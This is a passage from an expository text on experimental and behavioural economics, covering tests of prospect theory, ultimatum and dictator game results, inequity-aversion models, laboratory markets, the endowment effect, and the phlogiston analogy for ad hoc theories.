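In a 2025 working paper, *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu blamed Oprea's result on confusing instructions. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent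 chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Careless answers could also produce Oprea's result, since someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 nine times out of ten.

Oprea replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the training questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and about three-quarters of their individual valuation mistakes were in that direction. The link between mirrors and lotteries also remained. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they went through them.

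The critics seem right that the mean cannot separate a shared rule of thumb from inattention, because a few careless people could shift it in the direction Oprea reports. Most of the careful participants priced mirrors correctly but not lotteries, which suggests that risk itself matters. But both sides agree that errors can be mistaken for attitudes to risk, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this.

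Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck took a more direct approach in 2022. They presented several axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules in plain language and asked participants which ones they wanted their decisions to follow. Most participants wanted to follow them, but when they then chose between lotteries, they often broke rules they had endorsed. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out a conflict and let participants change either the choice or the rule, participants more often changed the choice, as Savage had.

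Slovic and Tversky got a different result in 1974. They gave people written arguments for and against Savage's position on the Allais problem, and few were persuaded to adopt it. People may find it more persuasive to see that they have broken their own rule than to read someone else's argument for it. They may also feel that they ought to give in. Still, many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants treated their violations as errors. That supports expected utility as a standard that people accept on reflection, but an economist predicting who will buy insurance needs to know what people do before anyone corrects them.

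### How economists now compare the theories

Almost every theory of risky choice has failed some test, so economists increasingly ask how well each one predicts. Drew Fudenberg, Annie Liang and colleagues proposed a measure in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). People disagree about what a gamble is worth, so no theory that gives one answer for everybody can predict perfectly. Completeness compares a theory's improvement on a simple baseline with the best improvement possible:

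completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

If the baseline's error is 100, the lowest possible error is 60 and the theory's error is 62, the theory achieves 38 of the 40 possible points of improvement, so its completeness is 95 per cent. Cumulative prospect theory was also about 95 per cent complete on 8,906 valuations of 50 simple gambles by 179 students in Zurich, with average winnings as the baseline.

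A high score is less impressive if the theory could have fitted anything. To test for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate random data sets that meet only basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and measure how closely the theory can fit them. A restrictive theory fits most of them badly. Bronars's random shoppers served a similar purpose, but this paper's measure, restrictiveness, captures how far a theory misses as well as whether it does. Cumulative prospect theory turned out to be quite flexible, although it has only a few adjustable numbers. Part of its 95 per cent score therefore reflects its ability to fit many patterns that people don't show.

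*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes the test stricter still. The usual score measures how well a theory fits the data once the economist has picked the parameter values that fit best. The new score also depends on how likely the theory made those values before anyone saw the data, so a theory scores lower if it allows many versions that fit badly.

Completeness also depends on the gambles. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment, and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks had to follow expected utility or prospect theory, with the shapes of the curves left open, while others had fewer constraints. The constraints improved predictions when there was little data, but the freer networks predicted better with the full dataset. The most successful networks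 valued each gamble partly by the other gamble in the pair. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that did almost as well. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles determines how much each function counts.

If a gamble's value depends on the alternative, a person need not have a single ranking of gambles. This departs further from the rational-actor model than prospect theory does, because it gives up consistency as well as independence. The fifty simple gambles used in Zurich could not have revealed this dependence, which may be why prospect theory looked almost complete there.

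No single theory has replaced expected utility. Most economists who study insurance, saving or financial markets still start from it, and prospect theory is the usual alternative. The models that predict choices best in large experiments are less restrictive than either. The replacements generally rule out fewer patterns of choice than expected utility does. For example, when s and λ both equal 1, prospect theory predicts the same choices as an expected-utility theory whose utility depends on gains and losses. If s and λ can take other values, prospect theory can fit everything that theory fits and more.

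An economist can restore prospect theory's testable content by estimating its parameters a, s and λ from one group's choices and then applying the same values to new gambles. The theory then predicts a definite choice for each gamble, and some of its predictions will be wrong. If she estimates the parameters afresh for every experiment, she tests the theory much less. She is then like a customer who works out a new price per kilo for each bag of cherries and so can't discover that a bag was mispriced.

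## Self-interest and markets in the laboratory

A gamble affects only the person who takes it, so experiments on risk can't show whether people are selfish. To test whether people maximise their own payoffs, economists need situations in which people can choose to give up money. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment did this by giving tokens to others. In the ultimatum game, some players reject offers of money, which leaves both players with nothing.

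### The ultimatum game

Two strangers have $9 to divide. One, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. If the responder accepts, each gets the agreed amount, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn who the other was.

Economists derive the selfish prediction by starting with the last decision and working backwards:

- If the responder refuses an offer of one cent, she gets nothing. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts one cent, and so she accepts any larger offer too.
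- If the proposer knows this and also cares only about his own money, he offers one cent and keeps $8.99.

The second step assumes more than the first. A proposer who offers $4 may be generous, or he may be selfish and afraid that the responder will refuse a smaller offer. It is harder to explain a responder who turns down $2 as selfish, because she knows exactly what she is giving up. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, therefore consider the refusals a bigger problem for the theory than the equal offers.

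In the first ultimatum bargaining experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs divide sums of four to ten German marks. According to Falk's *Bargaining experiments*, proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of the 21 offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

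Other researchers soon got similar results. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from several countries. About 71 per cent of the offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Larger sums made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment the pairs divided about three months' income, and 57 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent. In the United States, some responders turned down as much as $30 out of $100.

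The dictator game helps show whether proposers are generous or only careful, because the other person must take whatever she is given. In one experiment about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, a fifth gave half and the rest gave something in between. When other experimenters made sure that they couldn't see who had given what, about 70 per cent gave nothing. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick ran a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refused lost her own share but the proposer kept his. By the last five rounds every proposer was making the selfish offer. Much of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore prudence. But that prudence makes sense only because responders do refuse money, which payoff maximisation can't explain.

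### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early participants were university students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. The sum to divide was worth a day or two's wages, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules.

| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
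|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camps) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The highest average offer, 58 per cent, came from the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large canoes and have to share the catch. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift commits a person to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and puts her in a subordinate position until she does. Henrich and colleagues think that people faced with a strange game asked themselves which familiar situation it resembled. The Orma of Kenya named a game about contributing to a common fund after the village collections that pay for schools and roads.

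No group behaved as payoff maximisation predicts in both roles. Machiguenga responders accepted almost anything, but proposers offered more than they needed to. Hadza proposers offered roughly the amount that would earn them most, but only because Hadza responders refused so many low offers.

Two features of a society, how much people relied on markets and how much they gained by working together, accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more, which may surprise anyone who expects markets to make people selfish. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on fewer than twenty group averages and on the researchers' own ranking of the societies. Age, sex and relative wealth explained almost nothing.

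Henrich and colleagues concluded that economists could keep the rational-actor framework but should stop assuming that people maximise their own money, and stop treating preferences as determined outside the economy. Economists would give up more by making the second change. Stigler and Becker had advised them to assume that tastes are fixed and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. If the way people earn a living shapes what they want, that advice will fail for policies that change how people earn a living.

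### Putting fairness into the utility function

Fehr and Schmidt kept the assumption that people maximise and changed what they maximise. In their model, some people dislike unequal outcomes, particularly when they are the ones who get less. With two players, a person's utility is:

U = own money − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far she herself is ahead)

At most one of the two gaps is above zero. α is at least as large as β, and β lies between 0 and 1. If α and β are both zero, she cares only about her own money.

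Suppose a responder has α = 0.5. If the proposer offers her $2 of the $9 and keeps $7, her utility from accepting is 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.50. Refusing leaves both with nothing and gives her a utility of zero, so she refuses. If he offers $3, her utility from accepting is 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.50, so she accepts. The lowest share she will accept is α/(1 + 2α), which here is a quarter, or $2.25.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, another 30 per cent have 1, and the last 10 per cent have 4. A selfish proposer who knows these proportions, but not whom he is facing, can work out his best offer:

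| Offer | Chance that she accepts | What he keeps | His average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 30% | $8.99 | $2.70 |
| $2.25 | 60% | $6.75 | $4.05 |
| $3.00 | 90% | $6.00 | **$5.40** |
| $4.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The proposer should offer a third of the money even though he doesn't care about fairness, so the model explains high offers without assuming that most proposers are kind.

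### Whether fairness terms can fit anything

Bart Wilson, an experimental economist, thinks this kind of repair explains nothing. In an essay for Econlib, he considers a shopper who could have bought only oranges but takes two oranges and an apple. Nobody would say she suffers a "noncitrus-y disutility" from lacking an apple. Yet when someone gives up money to stay in charge of a decision, behavioural economists report a disutility from being overruled. In Wilson's view, they have taken the choice, added a motive they recognise from ordinary life, and presented that motive as a finding.

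Wilson is right if the only evidence for the motive is the choice it is supposed to explain. Fehr and Schmidt chose their four values of α to match results from the ultimatum game, so that match is likewise no evidence for their model. But they then applied the same values to other games, where the model's predictions could have been wrong.

In a public-goods game, for instance, four people each decide how much to put into a common fund, and every dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to each of them. Someone who contributes a dollar loses 50 cents, but the group as a whole gains a dollar. The model implies that even people who dislike inequality will contribute nothing if they expect one selfish person in the group, and that groups without such a person will be rare. In the final rounds of such experiments, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing. When players could pay to punish those who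 held back, the model gave a group of four a 61 per cent chance of meeting the conditions for full cooperation, and about 80 per cent of people cooperated fully. This is a rough success for the model, as Fehr and Schmidt said themselves.

Fehr and Schmidt's model plainly failed in the dictator game. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so he gains 2β and loses 1. The model therefore predicts that he will give until the shares are equal if β is above one half, and give nothing if it is below. Many dictators instead give something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt could accommodate them by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens, but the model would then rule out less because it would fit more behaviour.

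In three later papers on employment and other contracts, Fehr and Schmidt replaced their four types of person with two, making 60 per cent of people purely selfish and giving the other 40 per cent an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, accused them of changing the parameters whenever they needed to accommodate new data. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that the four-type version was very tedious to solve, that they had used the same two types in all three papers, and that those papers were not meant as tests of the theory.

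The change does more than simplify the model. Under the new numbers, a selfish proposer with $9 who offers one cent will be accepted 60 per cent of the time and earn $5.39 on average. To satisfy everyone he must offer $3.60, which leaves him $5.40. He therefore has almost no reason to offer more than a cent, but real proposers hardly ever make such offers. The two-type version does worse at the game that supplied the original numbers. Still, we can show this only because Fehr and Schmidt wrote the numbers down. They make the same point against their critics, who preferred to explain behaviour by the social norms that people bring into the laboratory. Without a list of the norms and a rule for when each applies, that explanation can fit nearly any result.

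Binmore and Shaked replied that players' behaviour changes with experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Rather fewer than half of beginners defect, but about 90 per cent do after ten or so trials. Players seem to be learning to maximise their payoffs, but this is weak evidence that they don't care about fairness, since someone who dislikes earning less than the other player will also defect once she expects the other to.

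A sharper test follows the same people from one game to the next. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, estimated α and β for each participant and checked them against that person's choices in other games. The model predicted fairly well for the group as a whole and less well for individuals. A theory able to fit anything could not have produced that result. It also suggests that α and β describe a person's character poorly, even if they are useful for predicting averages. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. Someone with those values would reject offers below about 24 per cent in the ultimatum game and give nothing as a dictator.

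### When competition makes people look selfish

Changing one rule of the ultimatum game seems to make the fairness vanish. In this version, nine proposers make offers to a single responder, who can accept only the highest. In an experiment with $10 at stake, the average offer started at $8.90, and the best offers soon approached the full amount. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries, and within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything.

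Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this whatever the players' values of α and β. A proposer who hates inequality can't prevent it, because someone else will outbid him. If he loses, he gets nothing and still ends up with less than the responder. If he offers slightly more than his rivals, he at least has a chance of some money. In the two-person game, the responder can enforce equality by refusing the offer. Selfish behaviour in a competitive market therefore doesn't show that the people in it are selfish.

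Vernon Smith, then at Purdue University, began running experimental markets in the 1950s and published ten of them in 1962. He gave each student a card. A buyer's card showed the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card showed the least he could accept. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone could accept at any time, a procedure called a double auction. Nobody knew what was on anyone else's card. When trading stopped, Smith started a new round with the same cards.

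A small market shows what the theory predicts:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most each buyer will pay | $10 | $8 | $6 | $3 |
| Least each seller will accept | $2 | $4 | $5 | $8 |

At any price between $5 and $6, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, so the theory predicts three trades at a price in that range. The possible gain is the three buyers' total value minus the three sellers' total cost, or $24 − $11 = $13. The price only determines how the buyers and sellers share that gain.

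In most of Smith's markets, prices moved close to the predicted level within a few rounds. Textbooks of the time usually justified the prediction by assuming many well-informed traders. Smith's markets had a couple of dozen students, each told only the highest price they could pay or the lowest they could accept.

His result has held up as well as any in economics. In 2020 Po-Hsuan Lin and colleagues analysed about 2,000 classroom experiments that teachers in several countries had run with nearly identical software. Prices and quantities in the double auctions were close to the theory's predictions, and the traders with the most to gain tended to trade first. The ultimatum games in the same data produced one of the theory's worst results, with responders accepting equal offers more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal ones.

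### Mugs, tokens and traders

Smith was testing a theory of markets. He told his student traders what each unit was worth to them, so they didn't have to consult their own preferences. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked what would happen if traders had to.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler first had students trade tokens whose cash value the researchers had set for each student. The students traded about as many as the theory predicted. The researchers then gave coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students, without regard to who liked mugs. After trading, the 22 students who most wanted a mug should have had one. On average, half of them would have started without one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds of trading, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs did. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay at most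 $2.25 to $2.75.

Thaler had called this reluctance to give up what one owns the endowment effect. Owners might instead be bargaining by habit, asking for more than they would accept. To test this, the three economists ran another experiment with an added group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive the mug or the money. Choosers and owners faced the same alternatives, since both went home with either a mug or cash. Owners valued the mug at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87.

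This is evidence against a single stable ranking of mugs and money. Owners received their mugs at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes. A theorist can restore consistency by treating "a mug I already own" as a different good from "a mug", as we did with the last apple and an apple. Prospect theory gives this distinction some testable content, because it implies that owners will generally ask for more than choosers, and never less.

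In a study published in 2003, the economist John List gave each participant at a sports memorabilia market one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45 per cent of professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did. Frequent traders among the collectors behaved like the dealers. List later found that dealers were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not trade for a living.

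People who are less attached to their possessions may simply be more likely to become dealers. To test this, List arranged for some randomly chosen collectors to trade more, and reported in 2011 that they became more willing to swap. This supports the idea that experience itself matters, though the sample was small.

Other researchers doubted that the effect had much to do with ownership. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants thoroughly, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared. When a team in Germany repeated the procedure ten years later, the gap came back. In 2010 Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard forced some students to trade in practice rounds, and those students showed no reluctance to trade afterwards. Perhaps inexperienced people keep what they have more because they are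 wary of trading than because they are attached to it.

On either account, the standard model describes practised traders better than novices. Pareto would have accepted this limit, since he confined economics to actions that people repeat until experience has corrected their mistakes. But economists also apply the model to families selling a house, which most do only a few times.

### Traders who choose at random

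A market can behave as the theory predicts even if its traders are not rational. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that picked every bid at random, without memory or learning. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the unit was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. In each of five markets, these "zero-intelligence" traders captured on average more than 97 per cent of the possible gains. Students in the same markets captured between 90 and 100 per cent.

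The small market above helps to explain why. The total gain doesn't depend on who trades with whom, as long as the same six people trade. If the $10 buyer deals with the $5 seller and the $6 buyer with the $2 seller, the gain is still $13. Some of it is lost only if the wrong people trade. For instance, if the $8 seller sells to the $10 buyer and the $5 seller is left out, the gain falls to $10. This requires a random bid of at least $8 that none of the three cheaper sellers has already undercut, which doesn't happen often. When it does, the trader left out is usually one who had little to gain.

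Most of the markets' efficiency came from the rule against trading at a loss. When Gode and Sunder removed it, efficiency fell in every market, and in one of them to about half. Refusing to trade at a loss is a little rational, but it falls far short of maximising anything.

A high share of captured gains is almost no evidence that traders respond sensibly to what happens around them, but Smith's prices are slightly better evidence. The random traders' prices varied much more than the students', and in 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders' average price can be far from the predicted level when the supply and demand curves are lopsided. People's prices come closer to the prediction in such markets.

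In Becker's 1962 model, shoppers who choose at random are also orderly as a group. They pick among the combinations of two goods that cost exactly what they have. On average they spend half their money on each good, so they buy less bread when its price rises.

Becker also showed that this doesn't depend on shoppers being poorer after the price rise. If shoppers have $20 each, and bread costs $2 a loaf and apples $1 each, they buy five loaves and ten apples on average. If bread then rises to $3 and everyone gets another $5, each shopper can still just afford that average basket. But the middle of the new budget line is $12.50 on each good, or about 4.2 loaves and 12.5 apples. Bread sales fall because the new line includes more baskets with fewer than five loaves than with more.

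He also considered people who, out of habit, buy last week's basket whenever they can afford it. After the same change, only those who had been buying more than five loaves can no longer afford their old basket. They have to choose a different one, and most of the baskets they can now afford contain less bread.

Friedman explained orderly markets by the survival of firms that happen to choose well, but Becker's account of shoppers doesn't require even that kind of selection. We should expect downward-sloping demand, and even an efficient market, from rational people and also from many kinds of irrational ones. So these results support a theory of markets, but repeating the experiments can't confirm that the individuals in those markets choose rationally.

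### Rational shoppers and disorderly demand

Irrational individuals can produce orderly markets. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that rational individuals don't guarantee them.

Becker's shoppers had fixed incomes, but in a whole economy people earn money by selling things, so their incomes depend on prices. Consider a baker who owns 12 rolls and always eats each roll with one apple. If rolls and apples both cost $1, her rolls are worth $12 and a pair costs $2, so she has six of each. If the price of rolls doubles, her rolls are worth $24 and a pair costs $3, so she has eight of each. She eats more rolls at the higher price because it has made her richer, and her choices still fit a stable ranking.

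The theorem concerns excess demand, which is the total that people want at given prices minus the total they own. If everyone maximises a well-behaved utility function and wants more, excess demand has three properties:

- It changes smoothly with prices, without sudden jumps.
- It stays the same if all prices double, since only relative prices matter.
- The value of everything people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

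Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that market demand need have essentially no properties beyond these three. Some group of perfectly rational people would produce any pattern with these properties, however strange, as long as no price gets close to zero. The group needs no more people than there are goods. Demand may rise, fall and rise again as the price increases, and a market may have several equilibria or move away from its only equilibrium.

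The proof lets the theorist choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely, and real populations may be much less peculiar than the ones it constructs. Werner Hildenbrand argued that total demand will slope downwards if households' spending patterns grow more varied as incomes rise, and he found in large household surveys that they do. If he is right, the order in market demand comes mostly from how people differ, and assuming that each of them is rational does little to explain it.

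This was discouraging for anyone hoping to test rationality with market data. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that the problem lay partly in the data. The theorem describes total demand as prices vary while everyone's possessions stay the same. Economists who also observe how individual incomes change can refute the theory, even without knowing what each person bought.

An example is a village with two residents, Ann and Bob. On Monday, apples cost $1 and rolls cost $2, and together they buy two apples and eight rolls. On Friday, the prices are swapped, and they buy eight apples and two rolls. They spend a total of $18 each day.

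We can't tell from these totals alone whether Ann or Bob chose inconsistently. Perhaps Ann eats only apples and had $2 on Monday and $16 on Friday, while Bob eats only rolls and had $16 on Monday and $2 on Friday. Both would then be consistent.

Now suppose we learn that Ann's income was $10 on both days and Bob's was $8. There were only two apples in the village on Monday, so Ann must have spent at least $8 on rolls. Her Monday basket would have cost at most $8 on Friday. By the same reasoning, she spent at least $8 on apples on Friday, and that basket would have cost at most $8 on Monday. Each day she passed over the other day's basket when it was cheaper, which violates the Weak Axiom, so no division of the food between her and Bob is consistent with the theory.

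Brown and Matzkin generalised this by writing out Afriat's inequalities for every person, with the unseen baskets as unknowns that must add up to the observed totals. They proved that the unknowns can in principle be eliminated, leaving conditions that involve only prices, incomes and totals. Besides the usual doubt about changing tastes, data that fail these conditions might mean that the market was not in equilibrium, with some buyers unable to get what they wanted at the going price.

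## The comparison with phlogiston

Economists sometimes call a concept phlogiston when they suspect a colleague invented it to save a theory. The name comes from the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from anything that burned. Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, applied it to the curved utility functions that economists use to explain caution about gambles. Paul Romer (2016), in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, applied it to the unexplained changes in productivity that some macroeconomists say cause recessions. Both targets are narrower than the rational-actor model as a whole.

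### What phlogiston explained

In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl argued that everything that burns contains an inflammable principle, phlogiston, and loses it in burning. He thought metals burn too. When tin melts in air, a powder forms on its surface (then called a calx, now an oxide), and Stahl took this powder to be tin without its phlogiston. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes his report that the powder turned back into tin when he stirred in a little oil, pitch or animal fat, which burn well and so should be rich in phlogiston.

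The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier later explained the same facts the other way round, with something joining the burning material instead of leaving it:

| What happens | With phlogiston | With oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | Phlogiston leaves the charcoal | Oxygen joins the charcoal |
| A metal turns to calx | Phlogiston leaves the metal | Oxygen joins the metal |
| Calx and charcoal, heated together, give metal | Phlogiston passes from charcoal to calx | Oxygen passes from calx to charcoal |
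| A fire in a closed jar goes out | The air can hold no more phlogiston | The oxygen runs out |

In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, the science writer Philip Ball calls phlogiston the "mirror image" of the oxygen theory and thinks it was hard to discredit because it was so nearly right.

Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why a metal gets heavier when it turns to calx. Iron gains more than a third of its weight. If phlogiston has weight and leaves the metal, the calx should be lighter. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston has an inherent lightness, so that a metal weighs more without it. A critic answered that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravity would be against Chardenon.

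In *Dissertation sur le phlogistique*, Guyton de Morveau tried to show with a balance that adding phlogiston could make a metal lighter. He put two equal lead cubes in each pan and slipped a strip of cork weighing 6 grains between one pair. In air, the pan with the cork sank. Under water it rose, and it took 28 grains to restore the balance. The cork had made that side lighter under water, so phlogiston might do the same to a metal in air. But air provides far less buoyancy than water. A litre of it weighs little more than a gram, so to take a third of the weight off 100 grams of iron, phlogiston would have to swell the iron by more than 25 litres.

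The idea that phlogiston had negative weight is now the best-known part of the story, but few chemists believed it, according to the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), he notes that defenders more often took the sensible view that a metal absorbs something from the air and also gives off phlogiston.

Lavoisier had made the first half of that claim hard to deny. He heated metals in measured quantities of air and found that they gained as much weight as the air lost. In 1783 he attacked phlogiston itself in a paper to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, which Best (2015) translates in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I*. He argued that chemists gave one name to things with incompatible properties. The calx of mercury turns back into metal with heat alone, so its phlogiston would have to come through the walls of the vessel and weigh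 nothing. Most other calces need charcoal, whose phlogiston evidently has weight and can't get through glass. Chemists also used phlogiston to explain both why some substances are caustic and why others aren't. Lavoisier called it "a veritable Proteus that changes form at each instant," after the Greek god who could take any shape.

### Curves that change with the task

Friedman and Sunder open their paper with Lavoisier's remark. Expected utility theory explains caution with a curved utility function, such as the square root, whereas a straight line would mean that someone cared only about the average payoff. Economists hope that a curve measured in one setting will predict choices in another.

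Friedman and Sunder compare this hope to blood typing. Nobody can guess your blood type from your age or income, but a single test predicts how you will react to any transfusion. If a person's curve is like her blood type, we should be able to measure it with one set of gambles and predict how she will bid at an auction or insure her house.

Mark Isaac and Duncan James checked this in 2000 by measuring the same people's caution in two ways. The first was a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays what she bid, so a cautious person should bid high, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. The second was the selling-price procedure that Grether and Plott had used, in which a cautious person should name a low price. The people who looked most cautious in the auction tended to look least cautious when they priced gambles, so no change of scale can make the two measures agree.

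These tasks may be bad measures, because bidders might bid high for reasons unrelated to caution and the selling-price procedure relies on independence. But the same problem turned up outside the laboratory. In 2011 Levon Barseghyan and colleagues examined the insurance deductibles households chose, the part of any loss they agreed to pay themselves. The typical household appeared more averse to risk when insuring its home than when insuring its car.

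Measured curves have also done little to predict the decisions people make in their work. Around 1980 Hans Binswanger offered more than 100 farmers in India a choice of eight bets, ranging from 50 points for certain to an even chance of 200 or nothing. Wealth, schooling, age and caste made no significant difference to how cautious the farmers were, but luck in earlier rounds did. Neither his measurements nor similar ones that Sillers made in the Philippines helped to predict whether farmers would adopt the new techniques of the green revolution. Sillers also tried to relate caution to how much fertiliser households put on their rice, but the results were inconclusive, which is weaker evidence than a clear finding that the two are unrelated.

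Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014) ask in *Risky Curves*, a book that grew out of the same work, whether attitudes to risk might be "a figment of theorists' imagination". They extend this criticism to prospect theory, which they consider another curve with more ways to fit old data, since by their count it has at least six adjustable numbers. This underrates the theory's ability to predict, because researchers have used choices between some gambles to predict choices between others fairly well. But they have rarely managed to use choices between gambles to predict behaviour in auctions, insurance or farming.

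### Bills instead of curves

Friedman and Sunder propose that economists start with a straight line and look for curves in people's circumstances. What matters is how much better off someone ends up after paying her bills. If she receives x, owes z, and pays an extra charge of a on each dollar she falls short, her net payoff is:

- y = x − z if she can pay in full
- y = (1 + a)(x − z) if she can't

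In their credit card example, someone who owes $1,000 at 2 per cent interest a month and pays $600 by the due date loses an extra $8.

Suppose a freelancer who values every dollar equally can have $1,000 for certain or an even chance of $600 or $1,400. What she does depends on what she owes:

| Her situation | Net payoff if she takes the $1,000 | Average net payoff if she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| She owes nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
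| She owes $1,000 and pays 2% on any shortfall | $0 | −$4 |
| She owes $1,000 and will go bankrupt if she can't pay, leaving her creditors to bear half the shortfall | $0 | $100 |

An economist who saw only a person's choices might conclude that the person was indifferent to risk one month, cautious the next and reckless the month after. Friedman and Sunder think American savings banks in the 1980s were in a position like this person's in the third month. Deposit insurance covered part of their losses, so some gambles that lost money on average were still worth taking.

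An advantage of this approach is that other people can look up what someone owes. It also predicts, for instance, that homeowners with larger mortgages will buy more life insurance and less optional fire insurance. But some of the circumstances Friedman and Sunder mention are no easier to observe than utility. They suggest that a poor member of a rich family might gamble heavily because a big win would bring him clout. An economist who can assume a gain in clout whenever he needs to explain a gamble has the same freedom as one who can change the shape of a utility curve.

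The approach also can't explain the pair of choices that Allais described if a person's bills stay the same from one question to the next. Someone who maximises her average net payoff is, mathematically, maximising expected utility with y in place of u, so she would never make both choices. Friedman and Sunder present their idea as a series of examples rather than a finished theory, and they keep the assumption that people maximise. They want to move the explanation from tastes to constraints, as Stigler and Becker recommended.

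### Whether people have a stable attitude to risk

The experimental economist Catherine Eckel agrees with much of this criticism, partly because one of her own experiments went wrong. In 2004 she and a co-author gave 115 people two tasks with real money and two questionnaires about risk, and repeated all four six weeks later. Each measure gave much the same result the second time. But the correlations between the two tasks, and between the tasks and the questionnaires, ranged only from −0.11 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Carelessness can't explain the low correlations, because careless people would not have repeated their answers, so the tasks apparently measured different things.

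Eckel nevertheless thinks that Friedman and his co-authors dismiss prospect theory too quickly. Their own book discusses a 1960 study of oil and gas operators whose utility functions bent sharply at zero, as expected if losses matter more than gains. She also suspects that people are more consistent than complicated tasks make them appear, because those with weaker mathematics find the tasks hard to follow.

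A much larger study from 2017 suggests something similar. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and tested 109 of them again after six months. People's reports of their own willingness to take risks had a common component, which was stable over the six months and related to real activities such as smoking. These reports agreed only weakly with what the same people did in laboratory tasks. So people probably do have a stable attitude to risk, but laboratory gambles seem to be a poor way to measure it. This is little help to an economist who needs a utility function, because nobody can calculate what a gamble is worth to you just from your saying that you are cautious.

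### Romer's phlogiston

Romer's complaint begins with a piece of accounting. If an economy's output grows by 3 per cent, and the labour, machinery and other inputs behind it grow by 2 per cent, then 1 per cent of growth is left over. In symbols:

%ΔA = %ΔY − %ΔX

Y is output, X is an index of inputs, and A is whatever is needed to account for the output that X doesn't. Economists usually call A productivity or technology. Moses Abramovitz called it "the measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and Romer calls it phlogiston. The equation can't be false, because it defines A.

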